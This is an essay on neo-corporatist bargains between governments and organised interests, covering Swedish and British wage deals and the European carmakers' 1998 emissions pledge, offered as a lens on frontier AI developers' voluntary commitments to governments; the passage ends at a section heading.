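# Neo-corporatist bargains between frontier AI developers and governments

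## What a corporatist bargain is

Neo-corporatism is a way of governing in democracies in which the state makes and carries out policy jointly with a few recognised interest organisations. The classic participants are peak associations, which are national bodies that speak for most employers or most unions and can commit their members. The arrangement centres on an exchange, the corporatist bargain, in which the state grants influence or regulatory latitude and the organisations give cooperation, information and legitimacy in return. Regulatory latitude is the freedom the state leaves to firms when it delays or softens rules, does not pass them, or does not enforce them.

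Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have been making promises to governments since the White House pledges of 2023, including in the accord of 2026. Over the same years, governments have often held back from imposing binding rules. Together, the promises and the restraint may amount to a corporatist bargain, a kind of exchange that political scientists have studied for fifty years. They know a fair amount about when such bargains hold and when they fail. That knowledge could help predict how the AI deals will turn out if they work by the same mechanism, but it could mislead if the resemblance is only superficial.

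### Schmitter's definition

"Corporatism" is a confusing term because Mussolini and Salazar described their own regimes as corporatist, and because to Americans the word suggests rule by big companies. In *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, Schmitter (1974) tried to free the term from its fascist past and its vagueness by using it only for a particular way of connecting organised interests to the state.

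Under his definition, each broad category of interest, such as metalworkers or farmers, has a single organisation. People or firms in that category must belong to it, and no other organisation competes for their membership. The state recognises or licenses the organisation, and sometimes creates it, and treats it as the category's only representative. In exchange, the organisation accepts certain controls on how it picks its leaders and on what it demands.

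Schmitter called this an ideal type and expected no real country to match it fully, though Brazil and Portugal, which he had studied closely, came near. He suggested assessing each feature separately, which allows the definition to be applied by degree, as most later writers have done.

The definition leaves open how each feature comes about, and Schmitter distinguished two kinds of corporatism on that basis. In state corporatism, the government imposes the features. It may shut down an organisation's rivals, order workers to join through the labour code, or make official recognition a condition for any organisation to exist. Schmitter's examples included Portugal, Spain and Fascist Italy. In societal corporatism, the features grow out of society. An organisation's rivals may merge with it or fade away, workers may have to join because the union runs services they need, and a strong organisation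 may force reluctant ministers to recognise it. His examples included Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Norway and Denmark, all with free elections and competing parties. Societal corporatism was later called neo-corporatism. Deals between AI developers and democratic governments could only be of this kind, since no government created the developers or chooses their chief executives.

A country's use of either kind can change over time. Grote and Schmitter observe that corporatist practice had already peaked when academics took up the word in the mid-1970s, then declined through the 1980s and rose again in the 1990s.

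### Pluralism, lobbying and delegation

Schmitter defined corporatism as a counterpart to pluralism, then the dominant model in American political science. Groups in a pluralist system mostly lobby. Any number of them may form, people join or leave as they like, several groups compete to represent the same interest, and the state licenses none of them.

*Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism* (Streeck and Kenworthy 2005), a survey of the field, distinguishes pluralist from corporatist groups in practice by when they take part. Pluralist groups have a right to be heard before a decision is made. Corporatist organisations also help to make the decision and then to carry it out, which includes getting their own members to comply. A lobbyist's job is done when the amendment passes, but the head of a union federation who agrees a wage limit with the finance minister still has to persuade the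 members to accept it.

A corporatist bargain also differs from simple delegation, because the organisation that carries out the rule has helped to write it. When a ministry pays a private laboratory to inspect lifts, the laboratory does not help to decide how safe a lift must be, and the ministry owes it nothing beyond the fee.

Streeck and Kenworthy describe pluralism and corporatism as two ends of a continuum, with different sectors of one country at different points along it. They also note that the same organisation may use pressure tactics and corporatist cooperation at once. So AI companies may be parties to a corporatist bargain even though they lobby heavily.

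### How the exchange works

Wage policy in the 1970s is the textbook case. Governments had promised full employment, which strengthened the unions. Strong unions won large pay rises, and these fed inflation. Most democratic governments could not fix wages by decree, either for constitutional reasons or because workers would not have accepted it, so they lacked both compliance and consent. In technical fields a government usually lacks information as well, because the firms know what a process costs and where it goes wrong, and the ministry does not. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) starts from the premise that politicians in technically complex areas increasingly rely on private actors, who have greater expertise.

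A union or trade association, for its part, wants standing, so that officials deal with it and ignore its rivals, and it wants to influence rules while they are still being drafted. It also wants to avoid legislation, either because a statute would cost its members money or because it expects officials to write one badly.

In rough outline, the government opens talks with a small number of organisations and offers them something their members value. In the wage deals that Streeck and Kenworthy survey, the offers included tax relief for low earners, better pensions, more spending on training and firmer legal rights for the unions. In exchange, the leaders agree to hold back their members' demands, and they persuade or pressure the members to go along. If wages stay down, the government renews the arrangement.

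Many of the rewards for restraint come later, often in a form that nobody has yet specified and no court would enforce. The Italian sociologist Alessandro Pizzorno called this kind of dealing political exchange, to distinguish it from both command and contract. Each side still has reasons to keep its word. The parties expect to meet again next year, and a reputation for cheating would spoil the next round. An organisation that has built up a large staff around its access to ministers would lose a lot if that access ended. Each side can also hurt the other, the unions by striking and the government by legislating.

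These reasons are not always enough. Streeck and Kenworthy report that unions in the 1970s often failed to deliver the moderation they promised because their members resisted, and that the concessions governments had to offer grew more expensive over time.

### Three conditions for success

Scholars have offered many explanations for why some wage bargains hold and others break down, from the size of the country to the politics of the government. Three of them also apply to bargains over other kinds of policy.

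Mancur Olson, an economist at the University of Maryland, argued that an interest group's breadth affects its incentive to avoid harming society. In his 1982 book *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, which he summarised for the magazine *Resources* in *Why Both the Right and the Left Have Failed*, he compared interest groups to wrestlers fighting over the contents of a china shop, who break more than they carry off. A narrow group keeps everything it wins and bears only a tiny part of the damage. But Olson made an exception for what he called encompassing organisations, such as those in Scandinavia and West Germany, whose members make up so much of society that they bear a large part of any loss they cause.

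The larger a group's share of national income, the more reason it has to avoid policies that harm the economy, even if its members are no more public-spirited than anyone else. Suppose a group's members earn 1 per cent of national income and bear 1 per cent of any national loss. A policy that brings them $1 million is worth having as long as it costs the country less than $100 million. If they earn half of national income and bear half of any loss, the same policy leaves them worse off once the national loss passes $2 million.

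An organisation with broad membership may still be unable to bind its members. Streeck and Kenworthy describe leaders as caught between a logic of membership, which means pursuing what members want today, and a logic of influence, which means making the compromises needed to keep access to government. Leaders who follow only the logic of membership have nothing to trade. If they follow only the logic of influence, they lose their members' confidence and can no longer deliver the discipline the government bargained for.

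It helps an association to have some hold over its individual members. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates his theory of groups, uses the term "selective incentives" for rewards that go only to those who contribute and penalties that fall only on those who don't. Examples include the closed shop and the professional certificate that only association members can get. Large groups need these incentives because each member would otherwise leave the effort to the rest. Very small groups can sometimes manage without them. In an industry with two large firms, each gains enough from joint action, and affects the other enough, that both have reason to bargain until they reach a common position.

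The remaining condition is the prospect that government will legislate, or use powers it already has, if voluntary cooperation fails. Scholars call this the "shadow of hierarchy". Much of the thinking behind the phrase comes from Scharpf's *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994), which examined how people coordinate by negotiating within an existing structure, such as a hierarchical organisation. People bargain differently when an authority above them could impose its own answer. Héritier and Eckert applied the idea to European industries that regulate themselves.

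A firm has a financial reason to keep a promise to government when breaking it would cost more. Suppose the promise costs the firm $10 million a year to keep, and a law would cost it $50 million a year. If breaking the promise raises the chance of the law from 10 to 40 per cent, the breach has an expected cost of $15 million a year, and the firm does better to keep its word. If the chance rises only to 20 per cent, the expected cost is $5 million and the firm does better to cheat. The incentive depends on how much a breach changes the probability of legislation, so a government that is certain to legislate, or that clearly never will, gives firms no reason to keep their promises.

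A government often turns to a bargain because it does not understand the industry well enough to regulate it. That lack of understanding also makes its threat to regulate less believable to the firms, which is a significant problem in technical industries.

### Private interest government

Most of the early research studied what Streeck and Kenworthy call concertation, in which the state persuades opposed groups, above all unions and employers, to take a common position on wages. The variety closer to safety regulation is self-government, in which competitors in one trade cooperate under some form of public licence. Streeck and Schmitter (1985) set out the theory in *Community, market, state : and associations?* and called the disciplined association at its centre a private interest government. The chapter opens *Private interest government* (1985), a volume of studies covering ten Western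 industrialised countries and trades as different as advertising and accountancy.

In a corporatist bargain, an industry association writes technical rules for its members, checks that they follow them and disciplines those who do not. The state recognizes the association and sometimes gives it material support. Streeck and Kenworthy explain why the arrangement appeals to each party. The state gets expert knowledge that it could not build up or maintain itself, and the association gains a secure public role. The member firms tend to trust their own representatives more than officials, and they avoid inspectors whose mistakes might cost them more than the rules do.

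Self-government by an industry association does not by itself make a private interest serve the public. According to Streeck and Kenworthy, the state must recognize cases where the two interests can be brought close together, provide incentives to close the remaining gap, and keep enough capacity in reserve to credibly threaten direct intervention if the association falls short. Otherwise, self-government can decay into capture, in which the regulated industry's influence leads policy to serve the industry at the public's expense.

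Some critics reject corporatist bargains even where they work. Streit (1988), in *The Mirage of Neo-Corporatism*, argued that private interest government would violate basic principles of democratic legitimacy and control, because it makes large organised interests partly or wholly responsible for carrying out what they have bargained for. He also found no solid theory to justify it. Streeck and Kenworthy concede that democratic corporatism, unlike pluralism, has no coherent normative justification. Its defenders have mostly argued that it delivers better results than the alternatives, such as lower inflation or safer products, so their case is weaker where results are poor or hard to measure.

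### Five questions to ask of any deal

The definition and the conditions together yield five questions that fit any arrangement between a government and an industry.

1. **Whom does the deal represent and bind?** This covers how much of the industry is inside, how much of the resulting harm falls on those who signed, and whether the signatory can make anyone else comply.
2. **Who gets privileged standing?** The usual form is privileged consultation, meaning access to officials and draft rules that is open to selected firms or groups and closed to others.
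3. **What does each side give?** A firm that promises what it was going to do anyway has given little. A government that shelves a bill with no chance of passing has given nothing.
4. **Who is the counterweight?** A counterweight is an organised party at the table whose interests oppose the firms', such as a union or a public interest group.
5. **What follows a breach?** Somebody has to be able to notice it, and somebody has to be willing to act.

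Olson gives a reason to expect the missing counterweight in the fourth question, rather than attribute it to a minister's oversight. Consumers share an interest in resisting producers' privileges, but in no major country do most of them belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers, because each would gain too little from the effort. A handful of large firms doesn't face this obstacle, so in most industries the firms will be organised and the people their products affect will not.

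To see how the questions apply, suppose an island state has forty ferries. One sinks, and the transport minister drafts a law requiring government surveyors to inspect every hull once a year, but she employs only three surveyors. The ferry owners' association, whose members run thirty-four of the ferries, offers to inspect its members' hulls and send her the results. She shelves the bill and agrees to show the association drafts of all future safety rules.

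The deal covers thirty-four of the forty ferries, and the association can bind those thirty-four because it owns the piers and can refuse them a berth. The association has privileged standing because nobody else sees the drafts. It provides inspections and data, and in exchange the minister gives up, for now, a law she had the votes to pass. Neither the passengers nor the crews have a seat, so there is no counterweight. An owner that breached the deal would lose its berth. If the association itself breached it, say by passing ferries with rusty hulls, the minister might revive the bill, but she would have to learn of the breach first, and her information now comes from the association.

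The island has a recognisable private interest government with two weak points, both of which get worse with time. The minister will lose votes for the bill as memories of the sinking fade, and she never hired surveyors who could check the results. If the island's three ferry companies instead had no association, and each had written the minister a separate letter promising to inspect its own boats, most of the five answers would stay the same. But nobody could refuse a company a berth, and a company that skipped its inspections would save money at the expense of the two that carried them out.

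### Single firms, and no unions

The AI deals are hard to call corporatist because frontier developers are single firms that compete with one another. Streeck and Kenworthy write that the "corporations" in neo-corporatism are associations of people or firms in similar positions who would otherwise compete, not large companies. They apply this distinction to Japan, where unions had a place inside individual companies but very little influence in national politics. Other scholars had described Japan as "corporatism without labor", but Streeck and Kenworthy prefer to call it enterprise paternalism because it did not rest on associations able to suspend market competition.

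Unions are usually missing from the AI deals too, and on the older, wage-centred view that alone would nearly rule the deals out as corporatist. Their absence is a weaker objection for corporatism of the self-government type. In Streeck and Kenworthy's account, self-government arrangements were often bilateral, between the state and one organised group, and some involved churches or social movements and had nothing to do with wages. The absence of unions therefore does not settle whether the deals are corporatist, though it leaves open who the counterweight is, if there is one.

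The lack of an association is harder to dismiss. Olson's reasoning partly answers the problem, since a few large firms can reach a common position without the formal organisation that a union of a million members needs. But such a small group has narrow interests. If a model seriously harmed the public, its developer would bear a small part of the loss, and a club of all the leading developers would bear only somewhat more. The developers are also competitors, so agreeing among themselves how fast to release products may require an exemption from cartel law, like the one democratic states gave unions so that they could bargain for whole industries.

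A government can still deal with such firms one at a time, giving each access and latitude while keeping the option to legislate. Whether this counts as a corporatist bargain depends on how much the associations achieved in the older cases and how much the threat of legislation would have achieved without them, which the definition cannot settle.

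## Two national wage bargains: Sweden 1938 to 1991 and Britain 1974 to 1979

Sweden is the standard example of a corporatist bargain that worked, and its bargain lasted about five decades. From the late 1930s its employers and unions kept industrial peace, later set wages together for most of the private sector, and helped to run state agencies, while governments mostly left them alone. Britain tried something similar in 1974 with a union confederation that had far less control over its members, and that bargain lasted about five years.

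### The Saltsjöbaden Agreement

Until the mid-1920s, Swedish strikes and lockouts were unusually large and long by international standards. The two main organisations were LO, the confederation of manual workers' unions, and SAF, the private employers' federation. Kjellberg (1990), in *The Swedish Trade Union System*, attributes their turn to cooperation largely to government pressure.

The Social Democrats took office in 1932 with a programme to pull Sweden out of the depression, and building work was central to it. A strike in the building trades in 1933 and 1934 put the programme at risk, and SAF prepared to widen the dispute into a big lockout. The government threatened coercive measures, and LO forced the unions involved to call off the strike. In 1935 a government inquiry, the Nothin Commission, gave LO and SAF a choice between writing their own rules for industrial peace and having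 the state step in.

They had reason to take this seriously, since Denmark and Norway had passed laws in 1934 on how unions counted members' votes on wage settlements. SAF also expected the Social Democrats to govern for a long time, so any new labour law was likely to go against employers. Some of the biggest exporters, including Electrolux and LM Ericsson, were sceptical of a deal, but the home-market industries won the argument inside SAF.

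LO and SAF signed their agreement in 1938 at Saltsjöbaden, outside Stockholm. It set procedures for negotiation and created a joint council to deal with disputes that could damage the economy. A second joint body, the Labour Market Committee, later produced agreements on safety stewards, vocational training, works councils, and time and motion studies.

The exchange went beyond the text of the agreement. LO refrained from using its influence over a friendly government to win laws against the employers, and it accepted their right to manage production. SAF stopped trying to force wages down by confrontation and to get labour laws passed through the non-socialist parties. On paper, SAF conceded little, accepting rules on notice of dismissal that Kjellberg describes as already common practice in industry.

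The state did not sign the agreement, but it gave employers and unions latitude to regulate themselves. According to Eurofound's *Efforts towards a new chapter in social dialogue* (2007), the two sides designed the agreement to keep the government from interfering, and until the 1970s it rarely did. The arrangement relied heavily on the parties organising themselves, which nordics.info's *Sweden’s Saltsjöbaden Agreement* calls perhaps surprising. The building strike and the Nothin Commission make it less so, because they had shown both sides that the alternative was government intervention.

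LO still had to be able to keep its promises. In 1941 it changed its constitution so that a strike needed the approval of both the union's executive and LO's executive, and members' votes on wage settlements became only advisory. SAF had been highly centralised almost from the start.

LO's members accepted the 1941 change calmly, though a 1928 law against strikes during the life of a wage agreement had provoked a huge one-day protest strike. Kjellberg suggests that they tolerated the new restriction partly because their own organisation was imposing it. The communist opposition in the unions was also weak by then, which helped. If Kjellberg is right, the government gained some control over strikes through LO that it would have struggled to impose by law.

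### Central bargaining and the agency boards

The 1938 agreement did not set wages. LO and SAF first negotiated a central wage agreement in 1952, and they bargained centrally without a break from 1956 until 1983. The pressure for central bargaining came mainly from employers. SAF wanted to stop firms from bidding up wages during booms, and it had to force LO into central talks in the 1956–57 round. A few years earlier, the finance minister had threatened to regulate if wages rose too far.

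Bargaining took place at three levels. LO and SAF agreed the central terms, the national unions and employers' associations adapted them to each industry, and union clubs then negotiated with managers in individual workplaces. Workplace pay often rose by more than the central agreement provided, which economists call "wage drift". This drift gave the clubs something to win for their members, which helped the unions keep members' support.

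LO had already found it hard to persuade its members to accept wage restraint for its own sake. It accepted wage freezes in 1948–49 and 1949–50, and in the next round wages rose by 23 per cent, including 6 points of wage drift. Two LO economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, proposed instead that the government hold down inflation with a tight economic policy while the unions concentrated on raising the lowest wages relative to the highest. Some low-wage firms would become unprofitable and close, and the state would help their workers move to growing ones. This "solidaristic" wage policy gave union members in profitable industries a reason to accept moderation, because it served equality as well as the government's inflation target.

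The bargain also gave LO and SAF a share in administration, through seats on the boards of state agencies including the Labour Market Board and the National Board of Occupational Safety and Health.

The board seats could carry a lot of influence. Johansson's *Undermining corporatism* quotes Göran Tunhammar, who became SAF's president in 1990. In 1989 he said that some forty agencies with power to issue regulations produced about three times as many as the government and parliament combined. He complained that some workplace safety rules probably went beyond what the law allowed, and that both the agency and ministry officials answered that the interest organisations had agreed to them. Tunhammar was campaigning against the boards, so his account may be one-sided, but it shows how the consent of LO and SAF could replace ordinary political control.

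Sweden's results were impressive for a long time. In several years of the 1960s, it lost fewer than 10,000 working days to industrial disputes. Iversen (1996) reports in *Power, Flexibility, and the Breakdown of Centralized Wage Bargaining* that the spread of manual workers' wages fell by about 54 per cent between 1970 and 1980. Among white-collar workers it fell by 26 per cent between 1972 and 1980. Unemployment was 3.1 per cent in 1982 and below 2 per cent in 1990, by which time about 80 to 85 per cent of Swedish workers belonged to a union.

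The bargain can't fully explain Sweden's low unemployment, since many Western economies had low unemployment in the 1950s and 1960s. The fall in wage differences is easier to attribute to it. Iversen finds that central bargaining is strongly associated with more equal wages across fifteen countries, with Austria as the only outlier. In Sweden, wage differences began to widen again in the early 1980s as bargaining moved down to industries and firms.

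### How the Swedish bargain ended

The unions were the first to break with the principles of 1938. By the end of the 1960s their members wanted more say over work and more job security, and the employers refused to negotiate on either. LO turned to parliament, which in the 1970s passed laws on employment protection, the working environment and, in 1976, co-determination. Until then, each side could expect the other not to use the state against it.

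LO went further with its proposal for wage-earner funds. Under the version its congress adopted in 1976, larger companies would have had to issue new shares to union-controlled funds each year, in proportion to their profits. Over time the unions would have become the main owners of much of Swedish industry. Parliament passed a much weaker scheme in 1983, after tens of thousands of people marched against the funds in Stockholm. A non-socialist government abolished the scheme after the 1991 election.

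The funds' effect on employers' expectations mattered more than the shares the funds bought. Johansson's study of SAF's archive shows that a group of activists on SAF's staff saw the funds and the co-determination laws as parts of one campaign for union control of business. They asked what LO would try next, and the agency boards looked like one channel it might use.

Central bargaining was losing its appeal in the engineering industry. The large firms needed skilled workers and wanted to reward them with bonuses and individual pay, but the solidaristic policy kept narrowing pay differences. Their skilled workers wanted more too, and the Metalworkers' Union was losing some of them to the union for white-collar staff. In 1983 the Metalworkers' Union and the engineering employers' association made their own agreement outside the talks between their confederations, LO and SAF, because both had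 found that they could do better without them.

The next round, in 1984, took place entirely between individual unions and employers' associations. The government then tried to restore coordination. In 1985 talks, LO and SAF accepted its 5 per cent guideline for wage rises, and they later made a central agreement for 1986 and 1987. But bargaining kept shifting between the central level and individual unions and associations, and in 1990 SAF closed its central bargaining unit.

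That year, the Social Democratic government proposed a two-year wage freeze and a ban on strikes. The leaders of LO and of all its unions except the Municipal Workers' Union had approved the plan. Members protested so strongly that the leaders had to disown it, and the government resigned. A new Social Democratic government replaced it. So even LO, which had far more formal authority than most union confederations, could not always deliver what its leaders had agreed to.

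SAF then withdrew its representatives from the agency boards in 1991. In 1992 parliament restructured those boards, and the unions lost their seats too.

Scholars disagree about why SAF left. Two Swedish political scientists, Rothstein and Bergström, argued in 1999 that it was reacting to a loss of influence. Governments had moved decisions from the boards to the agencies' directors during the 1980s, so SAF was getting less in return for taking part. Johansson argues that SAF left in order to remove the unions. Its leaders still regarded the boards as powerful and often noted that more than a third of the national budget went through such agencies. They complained that union representatives and officials outvoted them. An adviser wrote in 1990 that years of public criticism had not ended the system and that SAF ought to harden its approach. Another activist had predicted that if SAF left,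 the Labour Market Board "would collapse like a house of cards".

Johansson uses board minutes and internal memoranda, which are better evidence of SAF's motives than Rothstein and Bergström had. He traces theirs to a 1985 consultation reply and one interview. But he defines the "central" people in SAF partly by their support for leaving, so it is less surprising that he finds they had a plan. He also acknowledges that many others in SAF had doubts. In both accounts, SAF thought it was getting little for its participation.

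SAF also had other ways to influence policy. In 1978 it set up a lobbying unit and strengthened its campaigning, in part by founding a think tank called Timbro. The memorandum behind the 1991 decision proposed replacing board seats with direct contacts and public campaigning, and SAF expected to do better than the unions at both.

The same kind of decline occurred across Scandinavia. The political scientist PerOla Öberg and his co-authors argue in *Disrupted Exchange and Declining Corporatism* (2011) that the exchange lost value because each side had less control than before over what the other wanted. Using several decades of data from Denmark, Norway and Sweden, they report a substantial fall in the number of public committees with seats for interest organisations.

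In Sweden, both the bargaining organisations and the government lost much of their ability to deliver what they had once offered. The union confederation LO and the employers' confederation SAF had been able to offer industrial peace for most of the private sector, but from the 1970s they shared top-level bargaining with white-collar and public-sector groups that did not follow them. The country lost more than four million working days to a general strike and lockout in 1980. The government had once been able to offer full employment, but by 1991 open capital markets had left it little room to choose its own economic policy.

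*Disrupted Exchange and Declining Corporatism* still places the three Scandinavian countries among the most corporatist democracies in the world. In *Swedish Corporatism in Social Welfare Policy, 1986-1994*, Hoefer (1996) surveyed Swedish social welfare interest groups in 1986 and 1994 and found little change in how they and the government dealt with each other. The decline after SAF's exit seems to have been sharpest in labour market policy, where employers had the most to gain from leaving.

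### Britain's Social Contract

The British bargain began as an agreement between the Labour Party and its union allies. Edward Heath's Conservative government had passed an Industrial Relations Act in 1971 that restricted unions, and had imposed pay controls by law. A miners' strike led Heath to call an election in February 1974, which he lost. By then, Labour had spent two years working out an alternative with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national confederation of unions.

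Under the Social Contract, Labour would repeal the 1971 act, control prices, subsidise food, raise pensions and strengthen workers' rights. The TUC would encourage its unions to moderate their wage claims. The new government quickly did much of what it had promised, repealing the act in 1974 and passing the Employment Protection Act in 1975.

The unions' side of the bargain was vague. The TUC advised them to claim no more than they needed to keep up with the cost of living and to leave twelve months between settlements. With prices rising fast, even a union that followed this advice could ask for a large increase, and many asked for more. Retail prices rose by 24 per cent in 1975, and the annual inflation rate reached nearly 27 per cent that August.

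The government and the TUC then agreed on a flat pay increase of £6 a week for everyone except the highest paid. Jack Jones, the leader of the country's largest union, the Transport and General Workers' Union (TGWU), had promoted the idea. Ministers prepared legislation in case the voluntary limit failed, and they could penalise firms that exceeded it by refusing them price increases. A second limit followed in 1976, when the Chancellor, Denis Healey, made tax cuts conditional on the TUC's agreement to it.

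| Pay round | Limit on increases | Position of the TUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | £6 a week, and nothing for those earning above £8,500 a year | Agreed |
| 1976–77 | 5 per cent, but at least £2.50 and at most £4 a week | Agreed |
| 1977–78 | 10 per cent | Did not agree to the figure, but kept the rule of twelve months between settlements |
| 1978–79 | 5 per cent | Rejected |

For two years nearly all settlements stayed within the pay limits. Inflation fell to an average of 8 per cent in 1978. The limits were not the only cause, since the government also cut spending and the pound recovered after its fall in 1976. Even so, the episode shows that a weak confederation could deliver wage restraint for a time if its members believed there was an emergency.

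The bargain broke down over the 5 per cent pay limit for 1978–79. The TUC rejected the limit in September 1978, and the Labour Party's own conference followed in October. Workers at Ford went on strike and won a rise of about 17 per cent. The government wanted to punish Ford by withholding contracts and subsidies, but it had no majority in the House of Commons, which voted against the sanctions in December. Employers then knew they could settle above the limit without being penalised.

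Lorry drivers struck in January 1979 and won pay rises of up to about 20 per cent. On 22 January around 1.5 million public-sector workers stopped work for a day, and strikes by hospital staff, refuse collectors and gravediggers lasted for weeks. The government lost a vote of no confidence in March, and Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the election in May. Prices rose by 13 per cent over 1979.

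### Why the TUC could not hold its members

The TUC could not stop a strike or veto a wage claim. It had more than a hundred member unions, each with its own conference and rules, and managers and shop stewards, the workers' elected representatives, did much of the real bargaining in individual factories. Sweden's LO also had powerful workplace clubs, but they bargained within a central agreement and under a peace obligation, a duty not to strike while the agreement ran.

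A union leader who agreed to a national limit was therefore asking members to refuse money that their own employers were often willing to pay. In July 1977 the conference of Jones's own union, the TGWU, rejected his advice and voted to return to free bargaining. He retired the following year, and his successor, Moss Evans, preferred to leave wage claims to the members and their stewards.

The design of the limits made things worse by shrinking skilled workers' relative pay advantage. A rise of £6 a week was worth 15 per cent to someone earning £40 but only 7.5 per cent to someone earning £80. Toolmakers at British Leyland, the state-owned carmaker, went on strike over this in 1977, even though their own union's leaders opposed it. The Swedish engineering workers who broke away in 1983 had much the same grievance, but their union was willing to take up their case and their employers wanted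 the same thing.

Members also gained less from their restraint as time went on. Pay rose more slowly than prices in 1976 and 1977. Unemployment more than doubled between 1974 and 1977, and the government cut public spending in 1976 as a condition of a loan from the International Monetary Fund. By 1978 ministers were asking for a fourth year of restraint with little left to offer in return. This fits the pattern Streeck and Kenworthy described in the wage deals of the 1970s.

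The Social Contract did not bind British employers either. Their national body, the Confederation of British Industry, was not a party to it and could not tell Ford what to pay. In Sweden, the employers' confederation, SAF, had disciplined its members with some success for decades, so workers had less to gain from pressing a single firm for higher pay.

### One side leaves, or leaders fail to deliver

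The Swedish bargain failed mainly because strong organisations found better options. The engineering employers and the Metalworkers' Union could both gain from a separate deal, and SAF, the employers' confederation, came to believe that it would have more influence as a lobbyist than as a board member. SAF's power to bind its members had once made the bargain work, but it also meant that the whole employers' side left the boards when SAF did, and the unions could not keep their seats alone.

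In Britain the union leaders mostly wanted to continue the bargain, at least until 1977, but their members did not. The British government therefore had less warning than the Swedish one. SAF announced its opposition to the agency boards in 1985, six years before it left them. The British cabinet set its 5 per cent limit in July 1978 and had lost control of pay by the end of the year.

The threat of legislation also failed in both countries, for opposite reasons. Swedish employers had cooperated to avoid legislation, so they had less reason to cooperate once the laws of the 1970s had passed. British unions had seen Heath's law defeated and repealed, so they had little reason to fear another from a Labour government that depended on them. The Conservatives passed new laws restricting unions after 1979.

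Ireland shows that a bargain can last without a strong central confederation. In 1987, with unemployment at about 17 per cent and a heavy public debt, the government, unions, employers and farmers agreed on a three-year programme that limited pay rises to around 2.5 per cent a year in return for income tax cuts. They renewed it several times over the next two decades, and community and voluntary groups joined the talks from the late 1990s. Irish unions had much less central control than Swedish ones, and the share of employees who belonged to them fell from around half to around a third. But the union confederation put each agreement to a vote of its member unions, and the rest followed the majority's decision, which gave the leaders some of the authority that the TUC had lacked. The partnership broke down in 2009. Tax revenue had collapsed, so the government cut public-sector pay without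 the unions' consent, and the main employers' body withdrew from the national pay agreement.

### Did economic shocks decide these outcomes?

Each of these bargains ended during or after economic trouble, so their design may have made little difference. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, just before the Social Contract's worst year. Swedish firms became far more international in the 1980s, and the yearly outflow of investment capital grew more than fortyfold between 1980 and 1990. *A Common Neoliberal Trajectory* (Baccaro and Howell, 2011) compared fifteen advanced countries between 1974 and 2005 and found industrial relations moving in a similar direction across them, which fits a shared cause.

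Iversen's comparison of Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Austria gives the best reason to doubt that shocks were enough. All four are small, open economies with similar export markets, and all four had highly centralised wage bargaining in the 1960s and 1970s. To track centralisation over time, he built an index by squaring each bargaining union's share of union members and adding up the squares. One union covering everyone scores 1, and ten equal unions score 0.1. Where bargaining takes place at several levels, he weights each level by its authority.

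The four countries diverged on the index in the 1980s. Central bargaining broke down in Denmark and Sweden, while Norway became more centralised again late in the decade and Austria hardly changed. If the pressures on them were similar, domestic factors must explain the difference.

Iversen explains the Austrian case by the design of its wage bargaining. Austria's central bodies tried to steer the overall level of wages and left the differences between occupations to industries and firms, so skilled workers and the employers who wanted to reward them could get what they needed without leaving the system. Sweden's central agreement narrowed wage differences as well as restraining wages, so skilled workers and these employers had to break it.

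Norway fits both explanations less well. Militant unions in its booming petrochemical sector could push up wages for everyone, which gave other unions and employers a reason to return to central control. An economic shock therefore strengthened the bargain there. The comparison also covers only four countries, two of which have a separate historical explanation, so it is not hard to make the theory fit. Iversen himself gives a lot of weight to economic change, since he thinks new technology and foreign competition made flexible pay so attractive to engineering firms.

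The timing counts against the simplest version of the shock explanation. Swedish unemployment was below 2 per cent in 1990 and over 8 per cent in 1994, so most of the rise came after SAF had decided to leave the boards. In Britain, the revolt against the 5 per cent limit started when inflation was at its lowest for several years, and before the oil price rises of 1979.

It seems more likely that economic pressure increased the sacrifices each bargain required, and that the bargain's design determined who could refuse to make them. Ireland comes closest to a case in which economic shock alone ended the bargain. Its partnership had survived weak unions and falling membership for over twenty years, but the government had offered tax cuts and growing public budgets in return for wage restraint, and after 2008 it could afford neither.

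## The European carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide, 1998 to 2008

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission, the executive body that drafts the European Union's laws, that the average new car ACEA's members sold in the EU would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. In return, the Commission held back a law. ACEA had only eleven carmaking members, and officials could compare its target with each year's results. Of the European cases, this is the closest in form to an AI developer's pledge.

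### From 155 grams to 140

The average new car in the EU emitted 186 g of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 1995. In June 1996 the member states' environment ministers called for 120 g by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. Two departments of the Commission disagreed about how to meet this target. The environment department wanted taxes and sanctions, but member states had already turned down its tax proposals twice. The industry department, under the former German minister Martin Bangemann, wanted an agreement with the firms. The European Parliament opposed an agreement and wanted legal limits, and the carmakers expected Parliament to demand 90 g.

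Milor (2025), in *Beyond Voluntary*, reconstructed the talks from the archives of the French carmaker PSA, which include many of ACEA's confidential papers. She found that the carmakers were reluctant from the start. In 1997 they offered 155 g by 2005 and described this as far beyond business as usual. They based this figure on an outdated laboratory test. The test that had come into force that year gave readings about 9 per cent higher, so the offer was equivalent to about 169 g on the new test. The Commission replied that 155 g was business as usual at best. It warned that if the talks failed, legislators would divide the effort among the firms.

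The carmakers were also quarrelling over what form the target should take. In 1995 Daimler-Benz's cars emitted about 35 per cent more carbon dioxide per kilometre than PSA's, and Porsche's 76 per cent more. The French firms wanted a limit in grams per kilometre. The German association wanted a percentage cut, which suited makers of heavy cars, and pursued this with the Commission without ACEA's knowledge.

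The firms gave way after a workshop in Strasbourg in February 1998. The Commission presented ideas for a directive that included financial penalties and sales bans, and let them know that it would accept no target weaker than 140 g on the new test. Three weeks later ACEA offered 140 g. Within months, it had raised its proposed cut from 9.5 per cent to 25 per cent.

Environmental groups saw the agreement as a victory for the car lobby, but Milor thinks the Commission's industry department had the upper hand. Her documents are good evidence of what the firms feared, but they come from only one side of the negotiations, and the public archives are still closed. They also show that in October 1996, four months after the ministers had set the 120 g goal, Bangemann told ACEA he would reconsider it if the industry could show that it was unachievable. He and the carmakers both wanted to keep the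 Parliament out. Although his department preferred not to legislate, it used the Parliament's 90 g as a warning of what a directive might bring, and the threat was effective.

### The terms

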